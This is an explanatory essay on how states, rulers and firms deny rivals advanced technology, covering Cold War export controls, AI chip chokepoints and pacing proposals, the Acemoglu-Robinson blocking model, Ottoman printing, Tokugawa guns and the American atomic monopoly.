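# Monopolizing advanced technology to keep challengers from competing

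## What it means to deny rivals a technology

Technology denial means deliberately stopping others from acquiring or building a technology. States do this mostly through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign recipients. Firms use exclusive contracts, patents and secrecy. The longest-running Cold War example began in 1949, when the United States passed its Export Control Act and joined allies in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Until 1994, its members met in Paris to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

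An entrenched power is a ruler, state, group of states or firm that already dominates and acts to stay dominant. A challenger is anyone, at home or abroad, who might use a technology to compete with it. Denial can work without holding challengers down for good, because many who practise it want less than a permanent monopoly. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, lists aims that range from long-term denial to a short delay meant to bring a country to the bargaining table. Whether CoCom succeeded depends on which aim it is judged against. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's record, concludes that it clearly failed if its purpose was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military peer, but the verdict is less clear if the purpose was only to preserve a Western lead.

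### Leads, better products and shared restraint

An action denies a rival a technology if it makes the technology harder for the rival to get, holding the leader's own progress fixed. Denial is different from having a lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A country can have a long lead without denying anyone anything, simply by working faster. People often confuse the two because governments tend to pursue both at once. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. He called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). His programme included $52 billion under the CHIPS Act for domestic chip manufacturing and research. That money denied China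 nothing, since Chinese chipmakers could still buy and build the same things as before. The export controls he praised in the same speech were denial, as were the CHIPS Act's "guardrails", which kept subsidized companies from making investments in China that would undermine US security.

The size of a technological lead does not show how much of it came from denying rivals the technology. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the foreign technology it did obtain.

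A firm that wins its market because customers prefer its product takes only sales from its competitors. American monopoly law also distinguishes, roughly, between outselling competitors and shutting them out. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *United States v. Google*, the plaintiffs had to prove that Google had wilfully acquired or kept its power, as distinct from growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". The case is hard because Google had a good product and also shut out competitors. The court accepted that Google "has long been the best search engine", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. But Google had also paid $26 billion to be the default on phones and browsers, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these deals shut rivals out of a substantial part of the market, as Bloomberg Government reported in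 *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024).

Google's exclusive default deals did not stop competitors from writing search software, but they withheld users. A search engine improves by learning from what people type and click, so a competitor without users lacks an input to the technology. To that extent, the deals denied rivals the technology. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred exclusive default deals but still let Google pay for placement.

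Restricting a dangerous technology for everyone, oneself included, is different from denying it to rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a fairly pure version of universal restriction, in which each state would forbid the same research on its own territory. Most real proposals are less clear-cut. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress on the most capable AI models. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He added that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

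That last assurance makes critics suspicious, since a limit that preserves every competitor's position benefits the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Anthropic has since shown some restraint itself by delaying the training of a model, as Lotz (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. So the plan looks like both shared restraint among companies in democracies and the defence of a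 lead against China. It would become denial wherever its backers kept technology that they forbade others to have.

### Whom denial targets, and what it controls

The tools for denying a technology depend on the target. A ruler can use police and courts to deny it to his own subjects, but against a foreign state he has only control over his borders and suppliers, and whatever his allies will agree to. A firm can use contracts, patents, secrecy and any law it can get a government to enforce against its competitors. One measure can affect more than one target. For example, a US secrecy order on a patent application bars an inventor at home from disclosing the invention, usually to keep foreign governments from learning about it.

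The oldest way to deny rivals a technology is to control the materials it requires. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States, both meant for peaceful use. According to Goswami, the main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export controls.

A rival gains more from acquiring a machine than from acquiring a product, because one machine can make many products. In 1987 American analysts found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators learned that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules.

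Behind the machines lies knowledge, and a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that knowledge mattered most. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) ranked three kinds of export as the most dangerous:

- bodies of design and manufacturing know-how
- "keystone" equipment, the piece that completes a production line and lets the owner use all of it
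- products that come with sophisticated instruction in their operation or maintenance

The task force worried much less about ordinary product sales than about transfers of know-how, since a buyer can seldom learn from a finished product how to make another. A seller can also stop shipping goods, but know-how, once released, "can neither be taken back nor controlled". The task force therefore advised refusing exports that would be a revolutionary advance for the receiving country and allowing those that would be an evolutionary one.

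Much of this know-how is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and never fully write down, so controlling it means controlling people. Under the American "deemed export" rule, telling a foreign person about a controlled technology counts as exporting it. In 2025 US officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to keep staff of the chip-equipment makers Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing the companies' machines in Chinese plants.

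Finished products are much harder to control when people can easily copy them. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition, but academic papers and open-source software spread it anyway, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts.

The most sweeping method is for the authorities to forbid people from even trying to develop the technology, whatever they already own or know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that would limit computer code to 5 percent of an AI model's training data, so that the model would be poor at AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban research into new ways of making AI chips that inspectors could not track.

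### What it takes to build and run an AI model

An AI model like those behind current chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. To run the model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and uses the weights to predict the next fragment of text, called a token. It appends that token and repeats. Training finds the weights. It starts from random values, has the model predict existing text one token after another, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later rounds reward the model for solving problems and answering well. Training and running a model both require processing power, called compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips.

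Training needs far more chips than running, and simple arithmetic shows why. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, while training takes about 6, because working out the corrections costs twice as much as making the prediction. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text:

- training takes about 6 × N × D operations
- an answer of T tokens takes about 2 × N × T operations

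Training therefore takes 3D/T times as many operations as one answer. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 475 years, and 10,000 such chips would need about two and a half weeks. A 1,000-token answer takes one thirty-billionth as many operations as the training. At two bytes each, the weights fill 200 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a handful of chips.

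A company that serves hundreds of millions of people needs a huge number of chips to run its model, especially if the model reasons at length before answering, which uses many more tokens. A challenger with a stolen or published copy of the weights needs fewer chips because it doesn't have to serve all those people, and it doesn't pay for training. But a company with more chips can run more copies of a model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems were as efficient as the human brain.

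AI chips reach developers through a supply chain with few companies at each stage. One company designs the chip, another fabricates it with machines that few suppliers make, and a third installs thousands of chips in a data center with enough power and cooling for a developer to train a model there. According to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Each stage is a chokepoint, meaning that few suppliers control an input the technology cannot do without. American chip controls target the early stages.

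### The argument for a lasting monopoly

The general form of the argument has six premises. If the first five hold, the entrenched power has a working monopoly today, and if the sixth also holds, that monopoly will last.

1. **The technology decides who can compete for power.** Nobody without it can match its holder by arms, money or any other means. For AI this is the core of what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the dominance doctrine: the first actor to build AI far beyond human ability gains a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines that advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, so on this definition permanence is already part of the term.

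2. **It depends on inputs that the holder can control.** At least one input, be it plutonium, chips or trained people, has no substitute and comes from few places. The holder may own those places or have a firm agreement with those who do.

3. **The holder can detect and stop attempts to build it.** Detection has to come early enough to act on, and the action has to work, whether it is a refused licence or an air strike. In the dominance doctrine the holder uses its military superiority, or the threat of it, to shut down all other AI programs.

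4. **The holder will keep paying the cost.** Denial costs lost sales, enforcement and quarrels with allies. When a ruler denies a technology to his own subjects, he also gives up whatever they would have produced with it. Each successor has to accept the same bill.

5. **Knowledge does not leak faster than the holder advances.** A leak channel is any route by which knowledge or equipment passes from the leader to others, such as espionage, hiring or the study of products on sale. The premise tolerates leaks, provided that followers gain no more than twelve months of the leader's progress in any year. If they gain fourteen, a three-year lead is gone in eighteen years. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the gap to widen instead, once AI does the research that improves AI.

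6. **None of this lapses over time.** A small yearly risk adds up. With a 1 percent chance of failure each year, a monopoly has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a millennium. An indefinite monopoly needs a risk that keeps shrinking towards zero, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have argued that a dominant institution run by advanced AI could achieve something close to that.

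People concerned with AI and concentrated power take the argument seriously for two reasons. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective against a regime whose economy and army ran on AI, and that a single global hegemon would face no outside enemies.

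## Why rulers block some innovations and adopt others

A ruler may block a technology that would make his subjects richer, even though he lives off their taxes. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (working paper 2002, journal article 2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an innovation can raise a ruler's risk of losing power, which they call the political replacement effect, and that he may prefer a poorer country that he is surer of ruling. Economists still debate this explanation.

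Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers block innovations that threaten their power. They reject an older theory that powerful groups block new technology to protect their incomes, because a group strong enough to block an innovation could usually allow it and tax the people who gain from it. A ruler who expects to lose power cannot count on that money, because the winners cannot credibly promise to compensate him once he can no longer make them pay. British landowners expected to stay in power, so they accepted industry even though it hurt land values.

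### The model

The players are the citizens, a ruler and an endless line of possible replacements. Each citizen produces an amount A. An innovation costs nothing and multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1. Each period runs as follows:

1. The ruler adopts the innovation or blocks it.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be to replace him.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him.
4. If there is a new ruler, he makes his own choice about the innovation, and he always adopts it.
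5. Whoever is in power collects taxes, at the highest rate that does not drive citizens into hiding their output.

A ruler who loses power gets nothing from then on.

The cost of replacing the ruler, measured as a share of output, is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of its average. The average is μ if he adopts the innovation and γμ if he blocks it, where γ is at least 1. μ measures how entrenched he is, and γ measures how much of that protection the innovation would destroy. The cost can be negative if he is so incompetent that the country gains from his removal.

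Citizens replace a ruler who has adopted the innovation only if the cost is below zero, because his successor would offer them the same technology. They are less patient with a ruler who has blocked it. His successor would bring in the innovation, so they replace him whenever the cost is below α − 1. His chances of survival, which can't go below 0 or above 1, are therefore:

- ½ + μ if he adopts
- ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks

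He adopts if α times the first number is at least as large as the second.

Whether a ruler blocks an innovation depends on γ, and Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why it might be large. New technology can enrich people outside the ruling group, who then spend their money contesting power. It can also change where revolts are likely, so a ruler who had posted troops in known trouble spots has to spread them thinly. Finally, a ruler holds power partly because he suits existing conditions, and an innovation changes those conditions.

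As an illustration, the ruler's rents (what he gains from holding office) might be 10 without the innovation and 12 with it.

| Ruler | Survival if he blocks | Survival if he adopts | Expected rents if he blocks | Expected rents if he adopts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9 | 7.2 | Blocks |
| Secure | 1.0 | 0.98 | 10 | 11.76 | Adopts |
| Facing strong competition | 0.5 | 0.48 | 5 | 5.76 | Adopts |

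With these rents, a ruler blocks only if adopting would cut his chance of survival by more than a sixth. A secure ruler is in little danger whether he adopts or blocks, and a ruler facing strong competition has little security to protect. Under the model's formula, strong competition favors adoption even more. A ruler with no entrenchment (μ = 0) survives with probability 0.5 if he adopts an innovation worth 20 percent and 0.3 if he blocks it.

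The threatened ruler in the table corresponds to α = 1.2, μ = 0.1 and γ = 6. If only μ varies, rulers block when it is between about 0.06 and 0.33 and adopt when it is lower or higher. The model's main result is that blocking is most likely when competition is limited but the ruler still has power to lose.

A ruler is more likely to block an innovation when more of his income comes from sources that don't grow with technology, such as dues from serfs, because he then has more to lose if he falls from power but no more to gain from growth. If every ruler in the table also received 100 from such sources, even the secure one would block. Blocking would give him 110, while adopting would give him a 98% chance of keeping 112, which is worth 109.76 on average. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely because it makes the innovation more valuable.

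In this version of the model, blocking can also end on its own. Rulers sometimes fall, their successors adopt innovations, and output may eventually grow so large that the fixed income no longer matters much. Acemoglu and Robinson add that this could take a very long time.

Foreign enemies push rulers towards adoption, because a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose the threatened ruler would have a 50 percent chance of holding off an enemy with the old technology and a 75 percent chance with the new one. Blocking would then be worth 4.5 to him and adopting 5.4, so he would adopt.

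### Railways and factories in Russia and Austria

Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples of rulers blocking innovation are the Russian and Habsburg empires in the first half of the nineteenth century. They write that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". In Vienna, the Habsburg emperor Francis rejected a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and high officials opposed large factories because they feared an industrial working class.

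Both governments later changed course. After losing the Crimean War, Russia under Alexander II built railways, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. The Habsburg government began promoting industry after the revolution of 1848. Acemoglu and Robinson think the rulers' earlier fears were justified, since Russian industrialization created the urban workers who struck in 1902 and 1903 and rebelled in 1905.

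They use the same model to explain why some countries industrialized faster. British aristocrats had the House of Lords to protect them and could give up power slowly. Prussian landowners resisted industry in the east until the 1850s, when a new alliance with industrialists began to secure their position. American politicians faced too much political competition to block innovations voters wanted.

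The chronology does not fit this account neatly. Nicholas ordered the railway from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1842 over the objections of Kankrin, who opposed railways partly because he thought them a poor use of scarce capital. In Austria, a company opened a horse-drawn railway from Budweis towards Linz during Francis's reign, and the state was building steam lines before 1848. The economic historians David Good and John Komlos have found industrial growth in the western half of the Habsburg Empire well before the 1848 revolution that supposedly allowed it. If they are right, political blocking explains less of the empire's lag, and poor transport, scarce capital and a largely rural population explain more.

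Another problem is that nobody measured μ or γ. Acemoglu and Robinson infer how secure each elite was from the history they are trying to explain, and they themselves call for quantitative measures. Without such measures, their theory can explain why elites in China and the Ottoman Empire blocked change whether those elites were already insecure or were secure but would have become much less so with innovation. The quotations from Kankrin and Francis are good evidence that rulers feared the political effects of railways, but they don't show that this fear kept Russia and Austria behind.

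### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Printing with movable type spread across Europe from the mid-fifteenth century, but Istanbul had no press for Ottoman Turkish until the late 1720s, even though the sultans had adopted guns quickly. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) argues that the sultans got much of their legitimacy from religious authorities, whom printing threatened to weaken. Subjects who see a ruler as legitimate pay their taxes with less enforcement, so printing also threatened the sultans' revenue. Guns, by contrast, strengthened their armies and helped them collect taxes. European rulers already relied less on religious approval when printing arrived. In the paper's account, the sultans allowed Turkish printing once they too could rely on others for legitimacy.

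*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) quotes Busbecq, a sixteenth-century Habsburg ambassador, who wrote that the Turks rejected both printing and public clocks. He said they thought that printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures, and that public clocks would reduce the authority of the muezzins, who call people to prayer.

But the sultans probably never banned printing, though many histories report bans by Bayezid II in 1485 and Selim I in 1515. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. According to Blair (2023), in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, its earliest known source is a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. Schwartz found only two real decrees on printing. One, from 1588, protected European merchants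 who sold Arabic books in the empire, and the other, from 1727, authorized İbrahim Müteferrika to print in Istanbul. In the late seventeenth century, Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner, denied that printing was prohibited.

A narrower rule may still have existed. Pearse mentions historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that it stopped only non-Muslims from printing in the language of the ruling Muslims. This would fit with the Hebrew presses that operated in the empire from the late fifteenth century. Printing in Arabic script may also have started earlier than scholars thought. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s, which the government or forgers may have ordered.

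Some explanations for the slow spread of printing in the Ottoman Empire don't depend on the sultan fearing it. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists opposition from scribes, a weak market for printed books and the difficulty of printing Arabic script. If official opposition had been the main obstacle, printing should have spread faster after the sultan approved Müteferrika's press in 1727. Müteferrika had strong support from the authorities, but Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions to the nineteenth century. This delay supports the weak-market explanation. However, Müteferrika never printed Islamic religious books, which might have sold well. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, notes that scholars still disagree about whether he was forbidden to print them or didn't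 want to.

The Ottoman army provides better evidence for the replacement effect. In the 1790s, Sultan Selim III tried to introduce new military methods and reform the tax system. His reforms threatened the janissaries (the old standing infantry), the religious judges and the large landholders, who joined forces and deposed him in 1807.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the hardest case, partly because the best-known account of it is wrong. In a 1979 book, Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637 and went back to the sword. Japanese armies had used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth century, so this would be a striking success for technology denial if it were true.

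*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) explains that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. That account usually starts with the "sword hunt" of 1588, when the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons. The first article of the order included firearms, but the second mentioned only swords. Officials enforced the order mainly to stop peasants from carrying swords in public, so as to mark the difference between peasants and warriors. Peasants kept guns to shoot or scare off animals that damaged their crops.

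Local records show how common these guns were. Peasants in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns, while warriors had 200. After a major peasant uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, but his successor returned the guns in 1639.

People rarely used the guns on each other, which may be why outsiders thought they had disappeared. In 1610 the Tokugawa shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Historians also describe an informal understanding that lords and protesting peasants would not shoot at each other. The shogunate therefore controlled the use of guns far more than their ownership.

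The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth's narrower and more defensible claim that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and that peace was not the cause. "Ended" is too strong, but *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes extensive central control. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorized center for making guns and gunpowder. Gunsmiths there could not share their methods and had to report to the government before selling a gun. The shogunate later paid them a stipend even when they made nothing, so that they wouldn't look for other customers.

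These rules were aimed less at peasants than at the great lords, who had their own armies and had fought each other for power within living memory. In Sakai, another major gunmaking center, production eventually fell from a peak of 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year around 1700. That peak came almost half a century after the Nagahama monopoly began, so the monopoly alone cannot explain the decline. According to Galindo García, the sharpest falls came with the gun-licensing laws of the later seventeenth century. Villagers still wanted guns, and some bought them illegally from local makers.

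It is harder to say whether the controls slowed innovation, because the evidence doesn't separate their effect from other causes. The Japanese knew about flintlocks, which fire without a burning match, from 1643 but never adopted them widely. Restrictions on gunsmiths probably contributed, but Japan was also at peace and largely closed to foreigners, and farmers who used guns to scare wild boar didn't need better ones.

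Acemoglu and Robinson expect rulers to be less likely to block innovation when they face an external threat, and Japan fits this. After American warships arrived in 1853, falling behind became too dangerous, so the Tokugawa government let the lords rearm despite the danger to itself. Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains it had always distrusted, led its overthrow in 1868.

### Adopting a technology and denying it to others

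The shogun kept guns for his own forces, displayed them in ceremonies and restricted the lords' supply. Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model doesn't cover this case, because its ruler can only adopt an innovation for the whole country or block it completely. Many rulers have a better option, selective adoption, in which they use the technology themselves and deny it to people who might use it against them.

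A ruler can allow some uses of a technology and forbid others. Coşgel and colleagues model this by ranking the uses from θ = 1, the old way of doing things, up to the most productive use. The ruler's revenue is proportional to θ × e^(gθ), where g is negative if more productive uses weaken his legitimacy. Suppose the most productive use is θ = 3 and g is −0.5. Revenue is then 0.61 with no new uses, 0.74 if he allows uses up to θ = 2, and 0.67 if he allows everything, so he stops at 2. If g were below −1, he would ban the technology completely. The cost of monitoring usually makes restrictions less attractive.

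Rulers can also choose who gets the technology. Before 1850 the Prussian state was interested mainly in industry with military uses. Japan's new rulers after 1868 left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government. Governments have also kept technology from foreigners. While Britain was industrializing, it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled artisans.

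Suppose the threatened ruler in the earlier illustration can also keep the innovation to himself. Doing so gives him rents of 11, after he pays for enforcement and loses what his subjects would have produced, and his chance of survival stays at 0.9. He can then expect 9.9, compared with 9 if he blocks the innovation and 7.2 if he adopts it openly, so he monopolizes it instead of blocking it.

The secure ruler still does best by sharing, which is worth 11.76 to him against 11 for a monopoly, but only if he would remain secure once others had the technology. Suppose he is safe only because nobody else has it, and sharing it would cut his chance of survival from 1.0 to 0.6. Sharing would then be worth 7.2, and he would keep the monopoly. He would also keep it if the danger were small but he had more to lose. With the extra 100 in fixed income, a monopoly is worth 111 and sharing 109.76, so a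 2 percent risk is enough to deter him from sharing. If he also had no foreign enemies, he would not face the pressure that forced Russia and Japan to change course.

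## The American atomic monopoly after 1945

In August 1945 the United States was the only country that could build an atomic bomb, and it tried to keep this monopoly through secrecy, criminal law and the purchase of uranium ore. It had just won a world war and controlled nearly all the world's uranium output, but the monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected.

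### Blocking the steps to a bomb

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Separating the two is very laborious because they are chemically identical. The alternative is to put natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract. The reactor needs very pure graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons.

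A uranium bomb can work like a gun that fires one piece of metal into another. Plutonium would react too early in a gun, so a plutonium bomb uses shaped explosives to crush a ball of metal from all sides at once, a method called implosion. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme under General Leslie Groves, built both types. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). The Soviet Union's first bomb used plutonium.

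Congress tried to protect atomic knowledge through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. The Act gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb in a reasonable time. It required a licence to transfer or export uranium ore and barred anyone from taking part in producing fissionable material abroad. "Restricted data" covered all information about making atomic weapons, fissionable material or nuclear power, unless the Commission decided that it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

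The Act made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped to start the American project and had worked at Los Alamos, its bomb laboratory. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to exchange scientific information fully and to decide case by case how to share plant designs. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* records their 1944 agreement that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. Both documents were secret, and Congress passed the Act largely unaware of them. After Roosevelt's death, American officials had no authenticated text of the 1944 agreement.

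The cut-off denied Britain documents and plant designs, but British scientists still knew what they had learned at Los Alamos. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Britain was also entitled to a share of the uranium ore it bought jointly with the United States, and in 1948 it gave up most of that share for two years in exchange for limited technical cooperation.

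The American and British governments bought ore through the Combined Development Trust, set up in 1944 with Groves as chairman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that his staff first searched tens of thousands of documents and sent out geologists to locate uranium, compiling information on more than fifty countries. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. The richest source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. State Department records show that Belgium promised effective control of all uranium and thorium ore in its territories, and that the Trust signed a contract with the mining company's sales agent. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. The Trust also wanted thorium because a reactor can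 turn it into another fissionable kind of uranium.

The American measures left a route open at every step:

| Step to a bomb | American measure | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a bomb can work | None after August 1945 | Hiroshima was proof |
| Learning the physics and main methods | Secrecy, partly lifted in August 1945 | Published science, spying, independent research |
| Getting uranium | The Trust's purchases | Ore in the Soviet Union and the countries it occupied, captured German stocks |
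| Enriching uranium or making plutonium | Secrecy and limits on equipment exports | Soviet industry, German specialists, spying |
| Designing the bomb | Secrecy | Spies at Los Alamos, independent research |

### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Most American forecasts dated the first Soviet bomb too late, and Groves's gave the latest date. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb, heard from the industrialists who had built the plants. It concluded that the United States led by three to ten years in production facilities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

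| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 1947–1948 |
| June 1945 | Interim Committee | 1948–1955 |
| November 1945 | Groves, if the Soviets worked alone and in secret | 1960–1965 |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950–1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
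| July 1948 | British intelligence | By January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Same as July 1948 |

Groves told the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that he thought other countries could master the basic science in about two years but would then need many more to learn how to produce the material for a bomb. He considered this production knowledge, rather than the bomb's design, "the real secret". DuPont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors for the plutonium works at Hanford. Probably half of them had needed special know-how, which in some cases took American industry more than eighteen months to acquire. Groves thought a country could build a bomb in five to seven years if it got open help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which made precision machinery.

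This was a serious argument about tacit knowledge, but Groves based his estimate on the difficulties Americans had faced when nobody knew which methods would work and they developed several ways of enriching uranium alongside the plutonium route. He told the same senators that the Americans, starting again with their experience but no plants, could build a bomb in about two years. A Soviet team that knew which methods had worked would fall somewhere between those two cases. Under questioning, Groves admitted that his figure was a guess and said it might be too low, because people who knew some of these countries doubted that anyone there would dare to make the necessary mistakes.

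Many scientists disagreed with him. Time reported that the chemist Harold Urey did so before the same committee. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that a determined country could repeat the American work in about five or six years. Robert Oppenheimer and three other leading physicists had already written to the secretary of war in August 1945. In the *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, they told him that they could not outline a programme that would guarantee American dominance in atomic weapons for the coming decades, and that dominance might not protect the country anyway.

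American intelligence forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test became less accurate as analysts refined them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) attributes the error largely to assumptions about the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts relied on the timetable of the American bomb project and on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. They thought an ore shortage would offset any Soviet gains from German scientists or spying. Five days before the test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

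### Why the ore monopoly failed

The Combined Development Trust controlled most of the uranium that mines were producing, but far less of the uranium in the ground. In a December 1945 letter, filed as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves reported that the Trust's member and partner countries had 97 percent of uranium output from the countries then producing, and about 65 percent of the world's thorium. They had only 35 percent of the large, low-grade uranium deposits that might be worked in ten years or more if cost didn't matter, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves wrote that complete control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible, but he thought the Soviets could probably not use their own deposits "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

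Stalin's government disregarded the cost of using low-grade ore. Western ore could be more than 50 percent uranium, while some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 percent, so a Soviet miner might have to dig up at least 25 times as much rock for the same amount of metal. This would have been a heavy burden for a mining company, but a state that wanted a bomb could bear it because ore was a small part of the total cost. In Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's spending, all special operating materials came to about 5 percent. If they had cost ten times as much, the whole project would have cost about 45 percent more.

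The Soviets also found uranium that the Trust could not buy. Most of their early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where they had troops or political influence. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, thought the German stocks they seized in 1945 brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. By 1948, mines inside and outside the Soviet Union produced enough uranium for industrial-scale work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

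Western intelligence had good evidence of a large Soviet uranium programme. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except turning uranium ore into metal, and a shipping document later showed it going to a Soviet uranium plant. As Steury recounts, analysts worked out that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate they would match the roughly 500 tonnes used by the American plutonium programme in less than nine months. But the analysts put more trust in their estimates of Soviet ore supplies, and concluded that the Soviets could not sustain such a large programme.

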